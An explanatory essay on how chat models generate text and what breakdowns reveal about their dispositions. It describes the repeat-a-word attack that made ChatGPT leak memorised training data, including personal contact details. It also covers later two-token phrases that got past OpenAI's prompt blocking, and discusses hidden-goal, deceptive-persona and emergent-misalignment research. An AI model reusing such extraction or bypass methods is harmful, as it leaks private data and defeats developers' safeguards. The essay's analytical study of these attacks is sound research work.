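# What language models do when generation breaks down, and what it shows about their dispositions

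## How a chat model produces text, and how that process is pushed out of its normal range

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these networks, which their developers have trained further to reply like a helpful assistant. The replies are usually fluent and to the point, but they can break down under certain conditions. A model told to repeat one word forever may switch to unrelated text, and a model sampled with too much randomness produces gibberish. Two copies of a model left talking to each other can drift into subjects nobody raised.

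People disagree about what such breakdowns show. Part of the disagreement turns on mechanics, so the mechanics come first.

### One token at a time

The network works on tokens, which are chunks of text such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word, a punctuation mark, or sometimes a single character. As a rule of thumb, a token is about four characters of English text (*LLMs in Qualitative Research*, 2026). Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Barolo also says that until recently models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because the network received the word as chunks rather than individual letters.

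To continue a text, the network passes it through a stack of layers that produce a vector, a long list of numbers, for the last position. This vector depends on the whole text, not just the final token, because of attention, the operation by which each position draws information from earlier ones. The network then compares the vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The closer the match, the higher the token's raw score, called a logit. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, uses a toy customer-service agent with four possible next tokens. The token for looking up the order has a logit of 2.5, and the token for denying the request has a logit of −1.0.

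Logits can be negative and need not sum to 1, so a formula (below) converts them to probabilities. Software called the decoder then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw. The chosen token goes at the end of the text, and the whole computation runs again on the longer text. In the basic procedure, a 500-token reply takes 500 rounds. Many current models first write out reasoning that the user may never see, and they generate it through the same loop.

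The draw is the only random step in this procedure. Given the same weights, text and numerical conditions, the network always computes the same logits. A strange reply is therefore one draw from a distribution, and nobody can tell from a screenshot how probable it was. The distribution is also too large to read off directly. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows nearly 10^94 possible continuations of 20 tokens, so in practice researchers sample many times and count the results.

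The loop also creates feedback, which matters a good deal for breakdowns. Once a token is in the text, it counts as input just as the user's words do, even if it came from an unlucky draw, so an early accident can steer everything after it. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) treats generation as a system driven by its own output and asks, as a physicist would, which texts trap it, for how long, and how much noise it takes to get out.

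### Temperature

The formula that turns logits into probabilities contains one number that the operator can choose, the temperature T. If z_i is the logit of token i, the probability of drawing that token is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens j makes the probabilities add up to one. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 5, 3 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 1, which sum to 169.5, so the top token gets 148.4/169.5, or 0.88. Other temperatures give other splits:

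| T | Logit 5 | Logit 3 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

(Rounding makes the middle row add up to slightly more than one.) Raising the temperature narrows the gaps between the tokens' probabilities without changing their ranking. The top token is about 22,000 times as likely as the bottom one at T = 0.5, 148 times as likely at T = 1 and 12 times as likely at T = 2.

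The three-token example understates the effect of a high temperature. Suppose instead that one sensible token has a logit of 20 and 100,000 others, all nonsense in this context, have a logit of 0. At T = 1 the sensible token gets more than 99.9% of the probability. At T = 2 it gets 18%. Each nonsense token is still very unlikely, but there are so many that one of them is drawn 82% of the time. After a few such draws, the network is continuing text that is already nonsense.

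As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely token. Always taking that token is called greedy decoding. It involves no chance, but Hydari and Iqbal note that it can become repetitive. Setting T to exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so software that accepts the value switches to greedy decoding. As T grows without limit, the distribution flattens toward one in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this limit and the common remedies, which exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total p.

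Users are losing the ability to set the temperature of the newest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must remove the temperature parameter from their requests unless they turn reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. Google ignores the parameter from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards and plans to return an error in future models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that it can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Outsiders who want to study extreme temperatures now need a model with public weights or a commercial one that still accepts the setting, so evidence about temperature will tend to come from less capable models.

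### The context window and the chat template

The context window is the maximum length of text that the network can take in at one time. GPT-2's was 1,024 tokens in 2019, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 tokens, Anthropic lists a million for Claude Fable 5.2, and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists a million for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A million tokens is roughly four million characters of English, or several novels.

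Generating text does not change the network's weights, so its only memory within a conversation is the context window. The software has to supply the earlier messages again, in some form, for every new reply. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* explains that when a conversation outgrows the window, in the simplest case the earliest text drops out, often without the user noticing. It adds that quality can fall with length even while everything still fits. Many systems now shorten the history before it reaches the limit, which developers call compaction. In October, OpenAI made compaction run in the background by default in its Agents API (OpenAI, 2026). *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines one way compaction can fail, which is by losing side conditions attached to a task.

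The network receives a conversation as one flat sequence of tokens, which the software lays out in a format called the chat template. Before each message, the software inserts special tokens that mark a new turn and name the speaker, and after the message it inserts another that marks the end. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the three traditional roles. "System" holds the developer's instructions, which the user normally does not see, "user" holds what the person types, and "assistant" holds the model's replies. To get a new reply, the software ends the sequence with the marker that opens an assistant turn. The network continues from there, token by token, until it produces the end-of-turn marker and the software stops the loop.

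A chat model's reply is a continuation of a document whose next line is labeled as the assistant's. Developers used to be able to write the first words of that line and have the model continue from there. Google now rejects such requests, and they can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, which removes another way outsiders used to push models out of their normal range.

### Base models and the Assistant persona

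Nothing so far explains why the continuation should be helpful. A base model is a network that has only learned to predict the next token of a very large body of text, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that it "does not answer you." Given a question about the capital of France, it may well continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are a common kind of text.

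Lambert gives a longer example, in which the prompt is "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, correctly continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to Jeb Bush in Florida, John McCain in Arizona, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders, and ends by noting that 2009 was a common year starting on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, answers in two sentences that Bush was president in 2006 and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009. The base model is producing the sort of text found on the web, as it was trained to do, although its rambling can easily pass for a breakdown. Anyone who compares strange output from a chat model with "what a base model does" has to remember that such rambling is normal for a base model.

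Post-training, the later training that makes the difference, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns to predict good responses to sample instructions, written in the chat template. Preference training comes next. People, or a smaller model that has learned to predict their choices, compare pairs of responses, and training shifts the network towards the preferred kind. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

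Fine-tuning quickly changes the form of a model's output. In an exercise that Lambert sets for readers, a small base model with about a billion parameters starts out rambling, repeating the prompt and producing garbled role markers. After a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, it gives short answers and stops. Lambert estimates that a good start takes around a million instruction prompts, whereas Barolo puts the text used to train base models at trillions of tokens. This difference in scale does not prove that post-training is superficial, because a short course of training can change behaviour thoroughly. The imbalance is also shrinking as developers use more and more computing power for reinforcement learning.

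Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Assistant Axis* that a base model can play many characters by predicting what each would say, and that post-training teaches it to play one in particular, a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. Post-training makes this character, the Assistant persona, the model's default, which it plays unless something in the context points elsewhere. A developer can override the default, for example with a system message that asks for answers in the style of a pirate.

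### Four ways out of the normal range, and one that needs no push

Developers train and test their models on certain kinds and lengths of text, using certain sampling settings. In a degenerate regime, the input or sampling settings are far from that normal range, and the output tends to lose coherence, variety or relevance to the request.

Long repetition is the simplest to set up. A user asks the model to repeat a word endlessly, or the model falls into a loop unprompted, and the context fills with copies of one short passage.

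Extreme temperature means a T close to zero or well above one. The range that causes problems depends on the model. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that setting the temperature below the default of 1.0 may cause looping, although many earlier models worked well at lower values.

Context overflow occurs when the input is longer than the context window, or longer than the shorter length that the model can handle reliably. With windows of a million tokens, the shorter limit matters more in practice, and no product page lists it.

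In unattended self-conversation, someone connects two copies of a model so that each receives the other's replies as if a user had typed them, and lets them run, perhaps for dozens of turns. The temperature is normal and the messages may be readable, but there is no person who wants something from the conversation and would change the subject or end it when it stopped being useful.

These conditions act at different points in the process, which affects what one can infer from them. Raising the temperature changes only how each token is drawn from the logits, at least until odd tokens build up in the text and change the network's input too. Repetition changes the text the network has to continue and leaves the sampler alone. Self-conversation changes neither the sampler nor the text in any obvious way at the start, and any problems build up over many turns.

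Mode collapse is a narrowing of outputs to a few answers where many would be acceptable. The output can be as poor as in these other cases, but mode collapse occurs under normal conditions. Suppose a hundred people each ask the same model to name a character in a new story, and most of them get the same name. The request is ordinary, the context is short and the temperature is standard. Each reply is fine on its own, and the fault appears only when someone compares all hundred. Since no unusual condition caused the repetition, the explanation has to lie in the probabilities that the model assigns in everyday use.

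The other four are hard to interpret because each involves an unusual condition that could explain the model's behavior. People are interested in them because of what they might show about dispositions. A disposition is a standing tendency to behave in a certain way when certain conditions hold, whether or not they hold now. A glass is fragile, for example, even while it sits safely on the shelf. Every model is disposed to produce strange text under a strange enough condition, which by itself is no more remarkable than the fact that glass melts in a furnace. But people who collect these episodes usually take them to show something about the model that is also present in ordinary use, such as when it helps a user with a tax form. What does a model's odd behavior under unusual conditions tell us about the model?

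## Three views of what a breakdown shows, and where they part

There are three main views of what a breakdown shows about a language model's dispositions. On the uncovering view, a breakdown removes trained behavior that hides the model's underlying dispositions. On the malfunction view, the odd text comes from a disrupted computation and reveals no disposition. On the many-characters view, the network can produce many characters, including the Assistant, and a breakdown moves it from one to another.

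Suppose somebody asks a chat model to repeat the word "lamp" forever, and after several hundred repetitions it writes a paragraph in which a prisoner complains about a guard. On the uncovering view, the complaint is the model's own, and training had kept it hidden. On the malfunction view, a component failed and this paragraph happened to come out. On the many-characters view, the network has started writing a prisoner, as it might have written any other character, and the interesting question is why it was a prisoner. All three views are explanations of the same transcript, so reading it more closely won't settle which is right.

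### The uncovering view

The best-known support for the uncovering view comes from security research. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to print passages of its training data by telling it to repeat a word forever. They wrote that the attack lets the model "escape" its alignment training and fall back on its original objective of predicting text. They also warned that testing only the aligned model can miss problems, since ChatGPT had looked almost free of memorised text under the usual tests.

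There is good evidence that much of the base model survives post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, review work that breaks a network's internal activity down into features, patterns that each represent something recognisable, such as secrecy or sarcasm. Features from the base model mostly carry over to the post-trained one, and in one comparison fewer than 1% were specific to the post-trained model. They also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the chat template. The model continued the line as if it were a stray string in a Python notebook file, as a base model might, instead of writing a poem.

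On this view, a breakdown uncovers something beneath the Assistant, but people disagree about what it is. In the modest version, it is a text predictor with a lot of memorised material. In the ambitious version, it is an agent with its own aims that plays the Assistant for as long as doing so serves them. This agent is usually pictured as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. Marks and colleagues describe this picture without endorsing it, and they explain its most alarming consequence, which is that the shoggoth could drop the mask and pursue its own goals in conditions far from training. If this were right, breakdowns would be some of the most valuable evidence about a model.

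Nasr and colleagues' result supports only the modest version, because they found memorised text, which is not evidence that the model has aims. They also noted that a network trained on the whole internet can obviously produce hate speech, and that the purpose of alignment training is to prevent this. A bad result from the base model may therefore be weak evidence about the aligned one.

A harder problem for uncoverers is that post-training doesn't seem to be a removable layer on top of the network. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and cut the message off just before the result. One task, a dice probability problem, was among the model's favourites, and the other, a script for poisoning a city's water supply, was among those it liked least. Post-training concentrates on the Assistant's lines, so finishing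 a user's sentence is far from anything the model had practised. Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with the side of the coin that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. The preference showed up across 50 variants of the message, whereas the base model behind Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side about even odds.

Removing the chat format therefore doesn't recover an untouched base model. A defender of the shoggoth view can reply that the network itself has taken on the Assistant's preferences, which Marks and colleagues accept as one possible explanation. But in that case the network and the Assistant have roughly the same preferences, so the shoggoth is far less threatening.

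### The malfunction view

People who hold the malfunction view think of degenerate output the way we think of someone kicking a bystander during a seizure. Nobody concludes that the person is secretly violent, because the movement comes from a burst of electrical activity and bypasses whatever normally guides what the person does.

Their best case is a breakdown whose cause researchers have found. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced the failure to keep repeating a word to a circuit that normally responds to the first token of a text. Long repetition activates this circuit by mistake. When they held part of it at its usual value, the divergence stopped and scores on standard tests barely changed. They also found the fault in base models, which have no Assistant persona to escape from.

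High temperature is an even simpler case. In the earlier example of one sensible token among 100,000 nonsense ones, the network ranked the sensible token first at both temperatures, and only the sampler changed the outcome. It would be strange to attribute the gibberish to the network's hidden tendencies rather than to the operator's choice of temperature.

Marks and colleagues hold a version of the many-characters view, but they use this kind of explanation for some cases. For example, automated searches can find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that the network has learned to associate such strings with a more compliant Assistant. They think the strings exploit bugs, so that the network still portrays the Assistant but does it badly.

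The malfunction view explains why a breakdown starts, but often not what the model then writes. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the disruption leads to leaked training data. The comparison with seizures is also weakest here, because a kick during a seizure has no content. A model that breaks down may produce several paragraphs of grammatical English, and the weights that make one paragraph more likely than another came from training.

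A blunder can also reflect a real tendency. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that it does, answered that it doesn't, then apologised and corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple questions like this. The exchange is in a sense a malfunction, but the bias is still a disposition and would show up with other sums.

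In February 2026, researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* posed a similar choice about AI failures in general, asking whether systems will fail by consistently pursuing goals that nobody intended or by doing nonsensical things that further no goal. The answer need not be the same for every failure. The malfunction view is very plausible for high-temperature gibberish, but much less plausible when two copies of a model talk fluently for thirty turns and keep ending up on the same subject.

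### The many-characters view

Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a private thought for Claude Opus 4, saying that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal, and let the model finish the sentence. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips.

An uncoverer could read this as a confession. The three authors find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have encouraged a wish to make paperclips. But writing about AI often features an AI that takes over the world to make them, so when the network had to continue a text about an AI with a secret goal, it filled in the usual one.

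This explanation builds on the idea, also found in the Assistant Axis work, that post-training selects one of the many characters a base model can play. Marks and colleagues call their version the persona selection model. They stress that a network can't predict a character's words well without learning what that character believes and wants. They don't claim the theory is original, and they are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour it explains.

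The blogger nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, had already described the assistant as a character that developers specified very thinly and that networks filled in partly from what people write about language models. In replies to readers, nostalgebraist called the network a simulator and the character a simulacrum, and objected to descriptions of training that make it sound like taming a creature that was already there. If the creature was already there, nostalgebraist asked, "what was it before, then??" This is a good question for an uncoverer, because if post-training created a character where there was no particular one before, a breakdown has no earlier self to release.

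Narrow training on bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model express malicious aims on unrelated subjects. Marks and colleagues cite work on OpenAI's GPT-4o that found an internal feature with strong control over this change. The feature is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. So the training seems to have brought out a type of character the model had already learned from books and the web, rather than creating new malice.

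If characters are this easy to swap, the network may be only weakly tied to the Assistant. Lu and colleagues, in their work on the Assistant Axis, concluded that post-training ties models to that persona only loosely. The tie may also be changing. In April 2026 nostalgebraist, in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, reported an impression that assistant characters were becoming less coherent even as models became more capable. Two months earlier, Marks and colleagues had written that, in their experience, the persona selection model predicted behaviour no worse after 2025, a year in which developers greatly expanded post-training. Both reports are impressions, so they are weak evidence.

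One dispute is over how much pretraining still matters after post-training. In a comment on *the void*, a reader who posts as evhub imagined a network with only two characters, one good and one bad. Evhub guessed that more discussion of misaligned AI in the pretraining data might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, or about a factor of four, and argued that post-training decides the outcome because it applies many orders of magnitude more pressure. Another commenter replied that many different characters, including some deceptive ones, would behave well throughout training, and that the pretraining data could affect which of these the network ends up with. The reply's logic seems right to me, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

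The view can also explain too much, since almost any coherent text sounds like some character. Marks and colleagues don't apply it to every breakdown. They describe the word-repetition case as the Assistant persona "breaking down" while the network goes back to producing plausible text that isn't in any character's voice, which is close to what Nasr and colleagues wrote. Marks and colleagues report something similar when a user sends Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets. The model drops the Assistant persona without adopting another and replies with many lines of Python, apparently because the brackets make the conversation look like part of a program.

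The three views could therefore all apply to one episode, which might begin with a faulty circuit, continue as base-model text and end with a recognisable character. Their supporters disagree about whether we can infer how a model tends to behave when nothing is wrong from what it does in a breakdown. Uncoverers make that inference freely, while people who hold the malfunction view reject it. Those who hold the many-characters view infer only which characters the network can play and how easily it stops playing the Assistant. Judging between these positions requires a clearer idea of what it means for something to have a tendency that it isn't currently showing.

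### What a disposition is

Philosophers have worked on this for about a century, often with glassware. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts from the simple conditional analysis, which Ryle, Goodman and Quine all accepted:

An object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about.

The conditional analysis of dispositions, on which a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, has well-known counterexamples. If the analysis were correct, we could find a model's disposition by putting the model in the relevant condition and observing what it does.

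A fragile glass wrapped in packing foam doesn't break when struck, but it is still fragile, because the foam only blocks the process that leads from the blow to the breaking. Johnston called the foam a masker in 1992, and Bird later called it an antidote. Unwrapping the glass and striking it again would show that it was fragile all along.

Martin published a different kind of counterexample in 1994. A dead electrical wire is attached to a device, the electro-fink, that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live just in time. The wire is dead until then, but the simple analysis counts it as live because it would conduct if touched. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever someone tests it. Philosophers call a disposition finkish when testing for it adds or removes it.

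An object can also respond as if it had a disposition that it lacks. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, describes a character called the Hater of Styrofoam, who tears up any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. A dish within his earshot will end up in pieces if struck, but that doesn't make it fragile.

In Lewis's repaired analysis, a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus, roughly, if it has an intrinsic property B that would join with the stimulus to cause the response, provided the stimulus came and the thing kept B for long enough. The dead wire has no suitable B until the device supplies one, so it isn't disposed to conduct. A live wire on the reversed device is disposed to conduct, because it would have conducted if it had stayed as it was.

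He also describes a glass that is fragile because of one property. The moment someone strikes it, it loses that property and gains a different one that makes it break anyway. The glass was fragile and broke when struck, but its breaking didn't manifest the fragility it had before. This case is awkward for anyone who studies language models, because a prediction can come true even when the explanation behind it is wrong.

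Choi and Gundersen reject the counterexamples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They maintain that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. Lewis suspects that the dispute over masks may be only about how to describe the same facts. For language models, it often is, as long as people state the condition in full. Saying that a model is disposed to print memorised text is very different from saying that it is disposed to do so after hundreds of repetitions of one word.

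### Unpacking the glass or melting it

The uncoverers are right if a degenerate regime only removes the effect of post-training, like taking a glass out of its protective foam. The behaviour that appears would then show a disposition that the model had all along. But the regime may instead change the disposition itself, as melting the glass would. Molten glass doesn't shatter when struck, but that shows very little about how fragile the glass is at room temperature. Behaviour in such a regime would likewise show very little about the model's dispositions in normal use.

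Repetition, high sampling temperature and long contexts don't change a model's weights, but that doesn't settle whether its dispositions stay the same. Molten glass contains the same atoms as solid glass, yet it isn't fragile, because fragility depends on the state the atoms are in and heating changes that state. The nearest equivalent in a network is its activations, the numbers it computes from the current text, and these can change a great deal when generation breaks down.

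Pointing to a change in the activations doesn't settle it either, because every input changes them, even an ordinary question. Lewis considers a similar test for glass, asking what it would do if it were struck and all its intrinsic properties stayed the same. He rejects this test because a glass that couldn't bend or vibrate would never break, so a test of a disposition has to allow some change in the thing tested.

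How much a breakdown shows about ordinary use depends on whether the part of the network that normally produces the behaviour is still working and is producing it during the breakdown. Suppose a model flatters users because it represents what they would like to hear and adjusts its answers accordingly. If the same representation drives the flattery when two copies talk for hundreds of turns, their conversation is good evidence about ordinary use. If the copies flatter each other mainly because they are imitating compliments already in the context, the flattery has a different cause and is poor evidence about ordinary use.

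Another weakness of the comparison with foam is that foam is separate from the glass, whereas post-training changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. Philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can mask or remove the object's own disposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi thinks a glass isn't fragile if an inner property would remove its brittle structure at the first blow. Clarke, Fara, Ashwell and others have criticised this position. If Choi is right, a chat model whose own weights keep it from printing memorised text in ordinary conversation is not disposed to print it there, and an uncoverer has no hidden disposition to find.

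A filter that runs as separate software is much more like foam. Lewis describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with only because he has a very big brother. The disposition that protects Willie is his brother's. Likewise, if a model seems safe only because a filter deletes its worst replies, the safety belongs to the filter, and turning the filter off is a fair way to find out what the network does.

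It can be just as hard to say what in the network has the disposition. Marks and colleagues imagine a network with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to make Alice lie, or it might learn to use Alice for most questions and Bob for those about the Olympics. In the second case, neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Games, but the user still gets a false impression. The tendency to mislead is in how the network chooses its characters, so interviewing either character wouldn't reveal it.

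### Knowing, being able and tending

A locksmith knows how locks work and can open most front doors, but very few locksmiths are disposed to burgle houses. Knowledge, capability and disposition are also distinct in language models. A model's stored knowledge is the information in its weights that some input could bring out. Its capability is what it can do under favourable conditions, and its disposition is what it tends to do under given conditions.

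(Some philosophers draw the last line differently. Vetter bases her account of dispositions on what a thing can do rather than on what would trigger it. But she, too, counts something as disposed to break only if it breaks in a large enough share of the relevant cases.)

Breakdowns reveal stored knowledge much better than they reveal dispositions. If a model prints a long passage of its training data word for word, even once, the passage is almost certainly stored in the weights. But one malicious paragraph shows only that the model can write such paragraphs, which was already predictable from its training data.

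In ordinary use, too, a model can be capable of something it doesn't tend to do. Marks and colleagues point out that a base model can write high-quality code but often doesn't, because such code isn't always the most likely continuation. Post-training makes it do so routinely. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, without any chat format, and it changed the subject every time. This is decent evidence that the model tends to avoid such content even when it isn't writing the Assistant's lines, though it doesn't show whether the knowledge is in the weights.

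Since models pick their words by random draw, "tends to" has to mean something like "does it often enough". This fits Manley and Wasserman's account, in which a thing is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the specific situations that count as C. On this account dispositions come in degrees, so one glass can be more fragile than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main difficulty is how to count and weigh the situations, of which there are infinitely many. For a language model with a fixed prompt and fixed settings, the proportion is a probability, which researchers can estimate by sampling repeatedly. They still have to decide which prompts to include, and that choice can determine the result.

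Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, adds that a thing can have a disposition even though it might not display it when triggered. A model that refuses dangerous requests 95 times in 100 is disposed to refuse them, even though it might comply with the next one. A single lapse or strange reply isn't enough to show what a model is disposed to do.

### Four questions for the evidence

*Does the output come from pretraining, post-training or a fault?* One check is to put a chat model and its base model in the same condition. Post-training is probably the source if only the chat model produces the output, as with the coin flips, but probably isn't if both models produce the same sort of text. If a small repair to one circuit stops the behaviour, a fault at least triggered it, though the content may still have come from training.

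To test a disposition such as honesty during a breakdown, a researcher needs whatever makes the model honest or dishonest in ordinary use to still be working. Output that is no longer language suggests that it isn't. Fluent output is a better sign but not proof, because a network can stop tracking who is speaking and still write good sentences. Measuring the activations can help if someone has first worked out which ones matter in ordinary use.

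*Is the behaviour stable across runs and specific to the model?* Suppose a strange reply has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing on each run. A researcher who samples a hundred times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If ten thousand users each try the same prompt once, about ten will see it, and those are the replies that end up on social media. Even a behaviour that appears often may not be specific to one model. If models from several developers do the same thing in the same condition, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as their design or the internet text they were trained on, than the character of any one of them.

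*Does breakdown behaviour predict behaviour in ordinary use?* This question matters most for anyone who wants to know how a model will treat people, and it takes the most work to answer. Researchers would have to measure many models both during breakdowns and in everyday tasks, then check whether the ones that behave worst in one also behave worst in the other. The uncovering view predicts that they will, while the malfunction view predicts no relation. The many-characters view predicts that models that easily leave the Assistant character in a breakdown will also leave it easily under milder pressure, such as a long emotional conversation, whichever character replaces it.

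## Does endless repetition bring back the base model?

Repetition is the best-studied way to break a chat model. Researchers have measured the output and, in a few open models, traced the cause to individual neurons. Their work is also the main support for the claim that a chat model reverts to its base model when it breaks down.

### The ChatGPT experiment

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues studied how much training data an outsider could extract from a model. In July 2023 they found that gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model they tested, behaved oddly when told to repeat a word. They reported the fault to OpenAI in August and published in November. Others, including nostalgebraist, came across it in the meantime without realising that some of the strange text was training data. Nasr and colleagues didn't realise this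 at first either, because nobody can tell just by reading a paragraph whether a model is reciting it or making it up.

OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the team built a substitute. They merged four large public collections of web text into nine terabytes and indexed them so they could look up any string quickly. They counted a passage of output as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched the collection word for word. They chose 50 by checking news articles written after the collections were made. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap between the articles and the collections ran longer than 25 tokens, and the team doubled that to be safe.

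The count is conservative, because OpenAI surely used text that isn't in the nine terabytes. The team searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150, but only 70 of the 494 had matches in the collection.

They began with ordinary prompting, giving gpt-3.5-turbo short random snippets to copy out and continue, and collected 50 million tokens. Only 0.02% of those tokens belonged to a memorised passage, the lowest rate of any model in the study. The rate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that follows instructions but doesn't hold conversations, was at least 0.85%.

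In "Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models", researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. It did so several hundred times and then diverged, meaning it switched to unrelated text. Such prompts raised the share of tokens copied from training data about 150-fold, to roughly 3%. The team spent $200 and extracted more than 10,000 different memorised passages. The longest was over 4,000 characters of a website's terms of service, and others included contact details of real people, fragments of code and the whole of Poe's "The Raven".

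Nasr and colleagues describe the text after divergence as often nonsensical, with only a small fraction copied from any source they could identify. The 97% outside the well-known 3% matters just as much for what the breakdown shows. The memorised passages are a small and carefully filtered sample, so they shouldn't be taken as typical of what a model produces after it diverges.

The choice of word also made a large difference. Only words that are a single token in the model's vocabulary led to memorised text. With words of more than one token, the model either kept repeating correctly or declined the request. The team couldn't read the chat model's probabilities, so they measured the instruct model's instead. After about 250 repeats of a one-token word, its probability of writing the word again fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, the probability stayed above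 99% even after several thousand repeats.

Results also varied among single-token words. Repeating "company" produced memorised text 164 times as often as repeating "know". Some words made the model diverge less often, and some led to less memorised text when it did.

This pattern is hard to explain as repetition wearing down the Assistant persona. A request to repeat "company" forever is as tedious as a request to repeat "know", and a two-token word is no less tedious than a one-token word. How a word is stored in the vocabulary could easily affect a circuit but should matter very little to a character.

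The repeated word also influenced what the model wrote after it stopped following the instruction. Prompts with "book" or "poem" led to passages from novels and complete poems, and sexual words led to explicit material and text from dating sites.

Nasr and colleagues also took the 1,000 longest passages that the chat model had recited, gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each and let it continue. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had recited them all before. The instruct model completed 75%. The team concluded that the passages came from pretraining, because both models had memorised the same text, though they had probably been fine-tuned differently.

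### Later tests

In 2023 the team knew of no other production model with the same weakness. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the work, updates the count of memorised passages from ChatGPT to 27,171, for the same $200. The team also tried repetition on 12 open models, and all of them diverged, though at very different rates. OPT 1.3B diverged in 32.3% of attempts and Pythia 1.4B, which is nearly the same size, in 85.3%.

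But these models almost never diverged into memorised text. Two Pythia models did so in less than 0.05% of cases, and LLaMA 65B, a much larger model from Meta, in less than 0.14%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, and 0.35% of the tokens it then wrote were copied, from 23 documents in all. That rate is within the range for open base models, which copy about 0.1% to 1.4% of their tokens when given a few words of Wikipedia to continue.

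Divergence is therefore common, but the large amounts of memorised text were mostly specific to gpt-3.5-turbo. Many people know only the ChatGPT result and assume that divergence always produces memorised text.

The attack didn't work on GPT-4 when Nasr and colleagues tried it. Breitenbach and Wood, who worked on security at Dropbox, noticed that OpenAI had started to reject prompts that repeated a single token many times. In January 2024 they found that some two-token phrases, repeated thousands of times in the prompt, still made both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge (*Bye Bye Bye*, 2024). GPT-3.5 printed parts of the manual for a software tool whose name was in the phrase. GPT-4 printed a passage of Genesis, though not on every attempt.

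Their evidence is thinner than that of Nasr and colleagues. The longest exact match with the manual was 43 tokens, just short of the 50-token test, although the source is obvious. Still, it is enough to show that the single-token rule has exceptions. OpenAI had blocked the longer phrases too by the end of that month, though blocking prompts does not by itself repair the model.

*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that, among newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash still diverged from a repetition task while GPT-5-mini kept repeating. The experiment did not include an attempt to extract training data. Mixed results from two models can't show whether developers have fixed the underlying fault, and both models now have successors.

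### Attention sinks

Nasr and colleagues could only guess at the cause. Yona and colleagues later found the explanation, which starts with something language models routinely do in ordinary text.

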